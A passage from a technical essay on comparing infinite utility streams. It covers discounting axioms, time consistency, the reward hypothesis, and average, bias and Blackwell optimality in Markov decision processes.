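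Ord argues that such methods make it premature to adopt discounting or bounded utility just to avoid infinite totals. But he acknowledges that hyperreals add little to the ranking of streams. If one stream counts as better only when *every* free ultrafilter ranks it higher, the resulting order is exactly the overtaking order. An agent can rank more pairs by committing to a single ultrafilter, but Ord calls the order this produces "ineffable" and "arbitrary".

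Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them make the odd days decisive and half the even days. The difference between x and y would then be the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and the difference between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) would be the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2. Both results agree with the limit rule. The idea is promising, but he hasn't yet found a satisfactory general definition of such an average.

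The *surreal numbers*, discovered by John Conway, include the hyperreals and can be constructed without an ultrafilter. Zame's theorem would still apply to any rule that gave every stream a surreal value and satisfied strong Pareto and finite anonymity, because that rule would produce a complete ranking. A different number system adds possible values but doesn't determine which one a stream like x should have.

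Similar proposals exist for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) points out that any positive real number, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other. Real-number rewards therefore can't represent an outcome that matters more than any number of lesser ones. In work on cancer treatment, for example, designers wanted the agent to put avoiding a patient's death above everything else. Standard algorithms don't work with an infinite penalty, so the designers had to choose an arbitrary finite one.

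Alexander also describes an agent with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, the agent does well at first. But after press 1,048,576, it has to press the blue button another 1,048,576 times for its next million, and it would get more by pressing the red button that many times.

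Alexander considers hyperreal rewards of little practical use, because nobody can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter. He finds surreal numbers more promising, though he hesitates to call them practical. For simple tasks he suggests formal Laurent series, which record a reward as a list of amounts at different levels of importance. The larger of two rewards is the one with the larger amount at the most important level where they differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic rewards, which also put some objectives strictly ahead of others.

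These proposals deal with single rewards too large for the real numbers, not with adding up infinitely many ordinary rewards. If all rewards are at the same level of importance, x and y are as hard to compare as before. Combining the two ideas also creates a new problem. A future worth ω on every day would naturally have a total value of ω × ω, but Ord notes that his method already gives this value to (1, 3, 5, ...), whose running totals are 1, 4, 9 and so on, even though that future is worse on every day.

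### Value without an order

All these methods rely on the days coming in a fixed order. An agent's own days have such an order, but the agent may also care about people or planets that have no natural order, and listing them differently can reverse overtaking's ranking. The fixed-step rule and every free ultrafilter preserve overtaking's strict preferences, so relisting can reverse their rankings too.

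Ord sees no way to apply his method to an unordered collection of people. For value spread through space, he starts from a central point and adds up the value inside a growing sphere or cube, but the result can depend on the centre. For example, an endless street might have houses numbered ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... One outcome gives a unit of utility to every house with a positive number, and another gives a unit to house 0 and every house with a negative number. If we count outwards from house 0, the second outcome is always one unit ahead, but if we count from house 1, the first is. Physicists don't generally think that the universe has a privileged centre, so an agent that cares about all of space would need some other reason to choose a starting point.

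## What does discounting settle, and what does it assume?

Discounting ranks every pair of futures whose utilities stay within fixed limits, and it needs no ultrafilter to do so. If a stream has rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the discount factor is g, its discounted total is

r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + ...

If no reward is larger than R in size, the total is at most R(1 + g + g² + ...). The sum in parentheses is 1/(1 − g), because multiplying it by g removes its first term and leaves the rest unchanged. So the total can't exceed R/(1 − g), which is 100R when g is 0.99 and 1,000R when g is 0.999.

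Discounting gives every stream a finite total, so any two streams can be compared and the ranking is complete. The ranking satisfies strong Pareto because every period has a positive weight. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, any numerical score that satisfies strong Pareto must violate finite anonymity. Discounting violates it because a utility of 1 adds 1 to the total if it comes today but only g if it comes tomorrow.

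The bound depends on the limit on rewards as well as on the discount factor. If the reward in period t is 2ᵗ and the factor is 0.9, the discounted rewards are 2, 3.6, 6.48 and so on, each 1.8 times the one before, so their total is infinite. A stream that pays 3ᵗ is better in every period, but its total is also infinite, so comparing totals violates even weak Pareto. A factor below 1/3 would give both streams finite totals, but no factor works for a reward of tᵗ, which eventually outgrows any fixed rate of discounting. Unbounded rewards can still have a finite total if they grow slowly enough. For example, a reward of t in period t has a total of 1/(1 − g)² at a factor of g, or 100 when g is 0.9.

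### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans first derived discounting from axioms in 1960. Lauwers sets out a version from 1972, which applies to complete rankings of bounded streams. It has five axioms:

- *Continuity*: a small enough change to a stream can't move it drastically in the ranking. As in Diamond's theorem, the size of a change is the largest difference in any single period.
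- *Sensitivity*: changing only the first period sometimes makes a stream better.
- *Independence*: the comparison between two options for the first period doesn't depend on what happens later. The same holds for options covering the first two periods, and the comparison between two futures from period 2 onwards doesn't depend on period 1.
- *Stationarity*: as before, a shared first period never affects a comparison.
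- *Monotonicity*: a stream that is at least as high in every period is at least as good.

Koopmans proved that such a ranking must compare discounted totals, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The agent may first use a continuous function that never decreases to convert each period's amount into utility.

Independence lets the agent value a stream by adding up one term for each period. Stationarity requires that if period 2 counts g times as much as period 1, period 3 must count g times as much as period 2, and so on.

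Continuity then rules out a discount factor of 1, much as in Diamond's proof. If all periods count equally, adding 1/n to each of the first n periods of (0, 0, 0, ...) makes it as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), however small 1/n is. Continuity doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes to produce an improvement of fixed size. With a factor of 0.9 this doesn't happen, because a gain of 0.01 in every period forever is worth only 0.1.

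Neither axiom is enough alone. Overtaking satisfies stationarity and is perfectly patient but incomplete. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on give a complete and continuous ranking but violate stationarity.

I think Koopmans's theorem depends mostly on continuity, which a patient agent has an obvious reason to reject. Under this axiom, a gain of 0.01 in every period forever counts as a small change, but a patient agent would consider it larger than any gain in a single period. The theorem shows what the agent must give up to stay patient, not that patience is a mistake.

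Independence is also questionable. Koopmans didn't consider it realistic and adopted it to make the problem easier. Lauwers repeats an example from the economist Geir Asheim, in which someone prefers (0, 0.75, 1, 1, ...) to (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, ...). If every later 1 becomes 0.25, the period at 0.75 goes from the second worst in its stream to the best. A person who cares about the worst-off periods could then reasonably reverse the preference.

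### Keeping to a plan

An agent is *time-consistent* if it still prefers its original plan as time passes, provided nothing unexpected happens. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a familiar example of time-inconsistent preferences. Someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but 100 days later would rather have $100 immediately than wait a day for $110.

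A person choosing between $100 in 100 days and $110 in 101 days may at first prefer the $110, then switch to the $100 once 100 days have passed. This happens if the person divides each amount by one plus the number of days' delay. At first, the $110 is worth 110/102, or about 1.08, and the $100 is worth 100/101, or about 0.99. After 100 days, the values are 55 and 100. With a constant daily discount factor g, the preference can't reverse, because the extra day always multiplies the value of the later payment by g. The person waits for the $110 if g is above 10/11 and takes the $100 otherwise, however far away the payments are.

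If weights depend only on delay, they must be geometric for an agent to keep its plans as time passes. The agent now compares outcomes 100 and 101 days away by the ratio of the weights for those delays. In 100 days, it will compare the same outcomes by the ratio of the weights for today and tomorrow. To keep its plans, the agent needs these two ratios to be equal, and the same is true for every other delay.

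An agent that keeps changing its plans can end up with nothing. Suppose a prize starts at $1 and grows by $1 a day until the agent collects it, and the agent gives equal weight to today and tomorrow and none to any later day. Every day it plans to collect the prize the next day, but when that day comes it decides to wait one more, so it never collects the prize.

An agent can use other weights without changing its plans if it attaches them to dates instead of delays. If day t always has a weight of 1/t, the ratio between the weights of days 100 and 101 is the same on day 1 as on day 100. But the agent becomes more patient with age. On day 1, tomorrow counts half as much as today, and on day 100 it counts about 99% as much.

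### Goals as sums of rewards

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. Between 2019 and 2022, several papers showed which preferences fit this description.

Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that ranks lotteries over finite histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. The agent can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step causes, so the hypothesis is trivially true. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before that step. Practical algorithms generally need a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

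Their additional axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, brings in the discount. It requires that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The agent's attitude to gambles determines the strength. If γ(t) is 1/2, for example, these two gambles must be equally good:

- a 2/3 chance of t followed by history A, and a 1/3 chance of B
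- a 2/3 chance of t followed by history B, and a 1/3 chance of A

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the axiom implies that t followed by A has utility r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone and u(A) is the utility of A. Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum in which each step has its own discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences take this form if and only if they satisfy the five axioms.

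Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a simpler condition, *memorylessness*, under which a shared past never affects how the agent ranks two lotteries over the future. This is close to Koopmans's stationarity, but it only implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may be 1 or more. To get the undiscounted sum, they need a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which lets the agent exchange the pasts in one branch of a gamble without changing the ranking.

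These axioms don't require discounting because they only concern finite histories, whose undiscounted totals are always finite. Comparing endless futures requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every n from some point on, its first n steps are at least as good as the other's. With a discount factor of 1, this is the catching-up rule applied to expected totals, so it doesn't rank a policy that produces x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) against one that produces y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead use the limit of the running total, and they assume this limit exists when they prove that a best policy needs no memory.

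*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) includes an axiom, *horizon continuity*, that forces discounting in the long run. Suppose an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. The axiom requires the value of this hybrid to approach the value of the first policy as n grows. With a discount factor of 1 at every step, a switch that improves the remaining future by one unit adds one unit to the total value however late it comes, so the values never converge. Pitis's other main axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires the agent to rank plans the same way before and after it takes an action. It gives each state-action pair a reward and a discount factor, and the discount factor can sometimes exceed 1.

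Earlier work by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein kept every factor at or below 1 by assuming that utilities are bounded over all trajectories. If a step had a factor of 2 and no reward, repeating it in front of a trajectory worth 1 would give values of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Pitis objects that some of these trajectories can't occur. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which the same pawn moves to e4 forever.

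| Assumption | Value of a step followed by the rest of the history |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | reward + any positive factor × the rest |
| Temporal γ-indifference (Bowling and colleagues) | reward + a factor from 0 to 1 × the rest |
| Additivity (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | reward + the rest |
| Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity (Pitis) | reward + a factor that may exceed 1 at times × the expected rest, with discounting in the long run |
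| Bounded utility for every trajectory (Meyer, Epstein) | reward + a factor of at most 1 × the rest |

The reward hypothesis doesn't imply that an agent's utility is bounded. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many observations and actions, so there is a largest reward R. If every discount factor is below 1, the earlier bound applies, with the largest factor as g. But their axioms allow factors of 1, and then utility can grow without limit as histories get longer. Whether an agent's attitude to gambles should rule out unbounded utility is a separate question.

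### Goals that don't fit

Requiring a single fixed discount factor is more restrictive than the axioms. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to plans that start higher up and end on the low path. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that match the values of the best plans give −30 for staying high forever and −20 for staying in the middle, which reverses the agent's preference for the high path over the middle one. Every other fixed factor below 1 reverses it too.

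The errors caused by a fixed discount factor matter less if the agent always acts optimally. For any fixed factor below 1, Pitis can choose rewards that give the best policy its correct value. The errors are then in the values of worse policies, which still matter because a real agent may never find the best one.

Some goals violate the expected utility axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise fares while keeping the expected number of traffic violations to at most 1. Plan A brings in 5 units of fares with 1 violation, and plan B brings in 10 with 2, so the company must choose A. Then suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi operates at all. Before the flip, B has an expected 5 units of fares and 1 violation, which is allowed, and A has only 2.5 units of fares. The company prefers B until the coin lands on "operate", and then it prefers A. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints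 on expected totals, like this one, can violate independence and continuity, and that they make plans change when an uncertain event is settled.

Other goals fail only because a Markov reward cannot depend on the past. An agent that dislikes variance may first receive 0 or 1 by chance and then choose between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, it should choose whichever it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives the example of an agent that must take different actions in two states, where it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Both goals violate temporal γ-indifference, but a designer can often fix such cases by adding the relevant part of the past to the state.

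Combining people's time preferences creates a similar need for memory. Suppose an agent serves two people equally, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The average weight on a reward is 0.7 after one step and 0.53 after two, so the combined discount factor rises from 0.7 in the first step to about 0.76 in the second, and eventually approaches 0.9. If the agent averages afresh at each step, its plans can change. To keep to its original plan, it has to remember how much time has passed and gradually give the patient person more influence. Pitis returned to this problem in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023).

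*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can only represent goals whose values can all be compared and measured on a common scale. So if an agent with incomparable values leaves some pairs of finite histories unranked, no reward function can represent its preferences exactly.

More recent work moves further from a single fixed discount factor. *AdaGamma* (2026) is about discounting that depends on the agent's state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines more general discounting with sensitivity to risk. Both cite Pitis's 2019 paper. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* instead uses lexicographic rewards, so a single number need not represent every goal.

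### How little the far future counts

With a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after period 1,000 have a combined weight of about 0.0043, where a reward today has a weight of 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the agent would give up all rewards after that date to gain half a percent of R today. A higher discount factor makes this date later, but such a date exists for any factor below 1.

Koopmans's axioms don't determine the discount factor, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Lauwers reproduces Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber's calculation of how much a dollar invested today must return to be worthwhile. After 200 years, it must return about $16 at a factor of 0.9862 and $206 at 0.9737. After 1,000 years, the figures are about $1.1 million and $372 billion.

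Lauwers also gives an example in which even a very patient society destroys its forest. The society can use the forest sustainably, for a utility of 0.2 in every period. Or it can wait n periods at 0, cut trees at full capacity for n periods at a utility of 1, and then have 0 forever. If discounted totals are multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the discount factor, sustainable use is worth 0.2 and the plan to destroy the forest is worth gⁿ − g²ⁿ. The latter is about 0.25 when gⁿ is close to 1/2, which at a factor of 0.99 means waiting 69 periods. A more patient society waits longer, but at any factor above about 0.28, some plan to destroy the forest has a higher discounted value than sustainable use. Overtaking ranks sustainable use above all of these plans.

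Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally but gave it up because it conflicted with his other axioms. In his Nobel lecture, he called the resulting disadvantage to distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". Kenneth Arrow defended discounting because, without it, an investment with even a small permanent benefit could justify an almost total sacrifice by the first generation, which he thought was too much to demand of anyone. Lauwers replies that Arrow assumes later generations won't become poorer. If growth gives way to decline, discounting may harm people who are already worse off. Arrow's argument is also weaker for a single agent, since the one who makes the sacrifice receives the benefits.

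For a single agent, the chance of termination seems to me the best defence of discounting. If the agent has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of receiving the reward in period t is 0.99 to the power t − 1. Its expected undiscounted total is therefore the same as a discounted total with a factor of 0.99. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that termination can replace the discount factor in this way. The agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones, but it lives for only 100 periods on average.

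Such an agent can be uncertain about the danger and still be consistent. If its chance of surviving each period is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, its chances of surviving one and two periods are 0.7 and 0.53, the same weights as for the two people above. Surviving the first period is evidence that the danger is low, so its chance of surviving the next rises to about 0.76, as the agent had planned for.

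But this defence justifies discounting a future reward only by the chance that the agent won't survive to receive it. If the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance of living forever with a reward of at least 1 in every period, its expected undiscounted total is infinite again.

### Giving the distant future a vote

In 1996, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise based on two axioms, which rule out dictatorships of the present and of the future. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, changes to both streams after some date can never reverse that order. Discounting meets this definition when utilities lie between fixed limits, because late enough periods have too little combined weight to reverse the order. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the future* if the same is true of changes before some date, as when streams are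 ranked by their long-run averages.

Together with continuity and independence, her axioms lead to a score with two parts. One is a weighted sum over periods, usually a discounted one. The other depends only on the stream's long-run behaviour. If the stream converges, the second part can be its limit.

In the forest example, sustainable use has a limit of 0.2 and every plan to destroy the forest has a limit of 0. If the discounted part has weight w and the limit has weight 1 − w, sustainable use scores 0.2 and the best plan to destroy the forest scores about 0.25w. The society therefore keeps the forest if w is below 0.8.

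The criterion violates stationarity, so an agent that applies it afresh each day can abandon its plans. Suppose both parts have a weight of 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.9. A sacrifice of 1 unit on day 10 would raise utility by 0.06 forever, but the gain would start so late that it barely changes the discounted part. The higher limit adds 0.03 to the score. Evaluated on day 1, the sacrifice itself lowers the score by about 0.019, so the agent plans to make it. On day 10 it lowers the score by 0.05, so the agent refuses. Lauwers adds that in many models of economic growth no stream is best under this criterion. An agent may be able to keep postponing a necessary sacrifice, each time raising the discounted part slightly without lowering the limit.

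Many bounded streams have no limit, and for these the long-run part is non-constructive. It must give every stream a value that doesn't change when finitely many periods change, and the value of a sum of streams must be the sum of their values. A free ultrafilter can supply such values, giving (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) the value 1 if it treats the odd periods as decisive and 0 if it treats the even periods as decisive. Lauwers proved that any such long-run part yields a non-Ramsey set, so the difficulty isn't specific to ultrafilters. Nobody can explicitly describe Chichilnisky's ranking for all bounded streams, even though it doesn't have to satisfy finite anonymity. The ranking is complete, continuous and represented by a score.

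Restricting the criterion to streams with limits avoids the problem. Another option is to use a stream's lower limit, which is explicit but violates independence. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) both have a lower limit of 0, but their sum has a lower limit of 1.

Asheim and Tapan Mitra's *sustainable discounted utilitarianism* also avoids dictatorship by either the present or the future, and keeps stationarity. It works like discounting, except that it ignores any period that is better than the value of everything after it. Every plan to destroy the forest scores 0, because the good periods come before a future with value 0. The rule is explicit and complete, but it treats (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) as no better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), so it violates weak Pareto.

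## Does the problem arise when the environment is finite or computable?

The impossibility theorems concern rankings of all possible utility streams, most of which are too irregular for any finite text to describe. An agent may never have to compare such streams. If it only compares streams that eventually repeat, a simple explicit ranking is complete and satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

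A stream is *eventually periodic* if, from some day on, it repeats the same block of utilities forever. The two streams that overtaking can't rank are of this kind:

- x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)
- y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...)

At a discount factor of d, the total of y is 2d + 2d³ + 2d⁵ + ..., which equals 2d/(1 − d²), and the total of x is (1 + d²)/(1 − d²). Both totals are *rational functions* of d, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The total of every eventually periodic stream is also a rational function, because its repeating block adds up as a geometric series.

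As d approaches 1, the total of such a stream gets closer and closer to

A/(1 − d) + B,

where A is the stream's long-run average. The number B, which researchers on decision processes call the *bias*, measures how far the running total is ahead of a steady A per day, averaged over time. Both x and y have an average of 1. The running total of x is 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, ..., so compared with 1 a day it is ahead by 0, −1, 0, −1, and so on, and its bias is −1/2. The running total of y is ahead by −1, 0, −1, 0, and so on, which also gives a bias of −1/2.

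The ranking compares averages first and uses bias to break ties, so x and y are equally good. It agrees with the limit rule of Jonsson and Voorneveld, because the discounted difference between two streams goes to infinity if their averages differ and to the difference in their biases if their averages are equal.

The ranking is complete because any two pairs of numbers can be compared this way. It also satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose one stream is never worse than another and sometimes better. If it is better on finitely many days, the averages are equal and its bias is higher by the total improvement. If it is better on infinitely many days, the improvements recur in every repetition, so its average is higher. Finite anonymity holds because rearranging finitely many days changes only finitely many running totals, which affects neither number.

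This ranking also has a score if the possible utility levels are, for example, all fractions. A finite beginning and a finite block then describe each stream, so all the streams can be put on a single list, and any complete ranking of the items on a list has a score.

If each day's value can be anything from 0 to 1, no score can represent this ranking. For each z below 1, the stream (z, z, z, ...) and the same stream with its first day raised to 1 have equal averages but different biases. The scores must therefore leave a separate gap for each z, as with jobs ranked by health and then by pay. Ranking by the average alone removes the gaps but violates strong Pareto. Li and Wakker's *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* derives the long-run average from axioms that only require the set of streams being compared to include all periodic ones.

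### Streams that a program can generate

A stream is *computable* if some program outputs the utility of day n for any given n. Computable streams include all eventually periodic streams of fractions and many others, such as the stream whose good days are exactly the prime-numbered ones. Since each program is a finite text, computable streams can also be put in a list, so any complete ranking of them can be represented by numerical scores.

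For computable streams, a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity also exists without the axiom of choice. We can start with the Suppes-Sen principle and go through the pairs of computable streams in a fixed order, ranking the first stream above the second if the pair is still unranked. This defines a specific ranking, but no program can compute it.

This follows from the halting problem. For any program P, let h be the stream that has a 1 on day n if P stops at exactly step n, and a 0 otherwise. h is computable because running P for n steps gives the utility of day n. If P eventually stops, h contains a single 1, so strong Pareto ranks it above (0, 0, 0, ...). If P never stops, h is identical to (0, 0, 0, ...). A program that could always determine whether one computable stream is better than another could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which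 Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Discounting doesn't avoid this, since the argument uses only strong Pareto. But a patient agent, unlike a discounting one, can be unable to compare even streams that are far apart. One example is a stream that is 0 until P stops and 1 on every day afterwards, compared with (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...). Overtaking ranks the first stream higher if P stops and lower if it doesn't, so no program can make this comparison for every P. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent only has to run P for 68 steps. If P is still running then, the first stream is worse, because any days at 1 will come too late to make up for the days at 0.

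All the streams in these two examples are eventually periodic, whether P stops or not. An agent can calculate the average and the bias if it knows a stream's beginning and repeating block, but it may be unable to find out which block will repeat if it has only a program for the stream.

Many computable streams never settle into a repeating block, and the limit rule doesn't rank all of them. For example, Jonsson and Voorneveld's stream with no long-run average is computable, but the limit rule can't rank it against some delayed copies of itself.

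### Finite decision processes

In a Markov decision process, each action brings a reward and a possibly random move to a new state. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is *stationary* if the choice depends only on the current state. A process with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 stationary policies that don't choose at random.

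In a finite deterministic environment, a stationary policy produces an eventually periodic stream, because the agent must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. If the environment is random, the agent can compare streams of expected rewards. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, uses the fact that a stationary policy's expected rewards are the sum of a periodic stream and a stream with a finite total. Every stationary policy therefore has an average and a bias, and the same ranking applies.

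Jonsson points out that comparing expected rewards isn't suitable for a risk-averse agent. Together with strong Pareto, it makes the agent prefer an equal chance of getting 1 or 4 to getting 2 for certain.

The following process, adapted from Jonsson's main example, has three states and offers a choice only in the first.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 1 | Low |
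| Start | right | 0 | High |
| Low | continue | 0 | High |
| High | continue | 2 | Low |

Going left produces x and going right produces y. The standard definitions of an optimal policy give different answers in this process:

| Criterion | A policy is optimal if, from every state, ... | Is there always an optimal policy? | Optimal here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | no policy has a higher long-run average | yes | left and right |
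| Bias | no policy has a higher average, or an equal average and a higher bias | yes | left and right |
| Blackwell | no policy has a higher discounted total at any factor close enough to 1 | yes | left |
| Overtaking | its running total never falls behind another policy's, except by an amount that shrinks to zero | no | neither |

The "yes" entries apply to every finite process. Neither policy is overtaking-optimal here, and adjusting the rewards slightly wouldn't change that. If going left gave a reward of r instead of 1, its lead over going right would alternate between r and r − 2, so no policy would be overtaking-optimal for any r between 0 and 2. The failure also occurs in processes that involve chance. Jonsson cites a 1999 example by Andrzej Nowak and Oscar Vega-Amaya in which the process is ergodic, so the starting state doesn't affect the long-run average, but no stationary policy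 is overtaking-optimal.

### Discount factors close to 1

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell introduced the criterion now named after him and proved that every finite process has a stationary policy that meets it. For any discount factor below 1, some stationary policy is best, and each policy's discounted total is a rational function of the factor. Two different rational functions can be equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many stationary policies, their order stops changing once the factor is close enough to 1, and a policy that is best for all factors between that point and 1 is Blackwell-optimal.

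Every Blackwell-optimal policy is bias-optimal, but the Blackwell criterion also breaks ties by timing, so it ranks x above y. A perfectly patient agent loses nothing by accepting this tie-break but has no reason to want it. Some designers do want it. For example, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to train models that reason before answering. Among the policies with the highest chance of success, a Blackwell-optimal one gives the shortest responses.

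An agent could try to find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving the discounted problem with one high discount factor, but how high the factor must be depends on the process. In the example, if going left gives a reward of 0.99, going right has the higher bias, but going left has the higher discounted total at every factor below about 0.98. If the reward is 0.999, the factor must be above about 0.998 for going right to have the higher total. The required factor rises towards 1 as the reward approaches 1, but drops to 0 when the reward is exactly 1, because going left is then best at every factor.

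*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies how close to 1 the discount factor must be for every discounted solution to be Blackwell-optimal as well. It covers two-player games, which include the decision processes here as a special case. If g is the smallest factor above which this holds, 1/(1 − g) can grow like 2 to the power n/3 in a game with n states, so adding three states can double it. Any general bound requires some limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary, as the example with 0.999 suggests.

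Solving the problem with a discount factor below this threshold can give the wrong policy, even if the right one is also optimal at that factor. In an example from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), a Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every factor from 1/2 upwards, but at exactly 3/4 a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal is equally good. An agent that solves the problem at 3/4 might pick either.

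High discount factors also require more data when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − g)³ is sufficient, where g is the agent's discount factor. Raising g from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that number by 1,000 for the same error in the total.

### How much the axioms leave open

Jonsson shows that if a patient agent's ranking satisfies strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle for delayed streams, it must compare any two stationary policies by their averages and, if those are equal, by their biases.

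Someone who doubts that principle can start from strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity, additivity and a mild condition on shortened streams. Under any ranking that satisfies these five axioms, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies must also be bias-optimal. But a bias-optimal policy need not be optimal under every such ranking, because overtaking satisfies all five axioms and may have no optimal policy. Jonsson derives the full ranking by also assuming that the agent can compare all stationary policies and that its preferences are continuous in a suitable sense. He admits that he added these two conditions out of necessity and not for an ethical or economic reason.

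Both results depend on additivity, so an agent that cares most about its worst days may rank stationary policies differently without contradicting itself.

The restriction to stationary policies matters as much as the finiteness of the process. In a process with one state and two actions, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1, an agent whose policy can depend on the date can produce every possible stream of zeros and ones. The impossibility theorems for good and bad days therefore apply to the ranking of all policies, even though the process is about the smallest that offers a choice.

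The agent can still choose well, since taking the reward of 1 every day is plainly best. In any finite process, when the discount factor is close enough to 1, a Blackwell-optimal policy has at least as high a discounted total as every other policy, stationary or not. It is therefore at least as good as every other policy under the limit rule, even though the rule can't compare some of those policies with each other.

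An agent with limited memory can't produce most of the troublesome streams. If it has k bits of memory, the process has n states, and nothing happens by chance, it must start repeating itself within n × 2ᵏ steps. Its stream is therefore eventually periodic, although with 100 bits of memory the repeating block could be longer than 10³⁰ steps.

### Infinitely many states

If a process has infinitely many states, the state can record the date. A stationary policy can then take a different action every day, so stationary policies can also produce every stream of zeros and ones.

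There may also be no best policy. Suppose that on day n the agent can either settle for a reward of 1 − 1/n on every later day or wait, with no reward that day. Settling on day 10 gives a long-run average reward of 0.9 and settling on day 100 gives 0.99, so settling later is always better, but never settling gives 0. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) proves that a best stationary policy exists if the average varies continuously with the policy. That condition fails here because policies that settle later and later get closer to the policy that never settles, but their averages approach 1 instead of 0.

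The two ways of calculating bias, taking the limit of discounted differences and averaging the leads over time, always give the same optimal policies in a finite process. Jonsson notes that in an infinite process, a policy can be optimal by the first method but not by the second. He also proves, without assuming a finite process, that any policy optimal by the second method is optimal under every ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, additivity and a version of the compensation principle for streams without a long-run average.

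### Unknown environments

So far, the agent has known how the process works. If it doesn't, it can rank streams consistently and still have no way of finding the best policy. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 every day and the other to 0, with no way back from either. An agent that knows nothing else about the doors will choose wrongly half the time, and what it learns afterwards can't help.

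Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give a learning method for processes with irreversible choices of this kind. The agent needs to know which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or the rewards. The method uses this knowledge to divide the process into regions within which the agent can always return to any state. It estimates the best average reward in each region, then works out whether the agent should stay there or leave for another. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, after finitely many steps the method's policies have the highest possible average reward. But the data may have to come from a simulator or from several runs, since a single run may never visit some of the regions that matter.

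Learning can be difficult even if every mistake is reversible. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies and noisy rewards. The first policy averages a reward of 2 per step and the second averages 2 + θ, where θ is a small unknown number that may be negative. Moving into the first policy's loop gives a reward of 3, while moving into the second's gives none. If θ is exactly 0, the first policy is better because it has the higher bias, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better. No finite number of observations can show that θ is exactly 0.

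Boone and Tuynman's algorithm avoids this problem by treating estimated differences as ties if they are below a margin, which is t^(−1/4) after t steps. The margin is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Its estimation errors shrink faster than the margin, so its chance of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for average, bias and Blackwell optimality. But if θ were 0.001, the margin would fall to that size only after about a trillion steps, and until then the algorithm could go on recommending the first policy.

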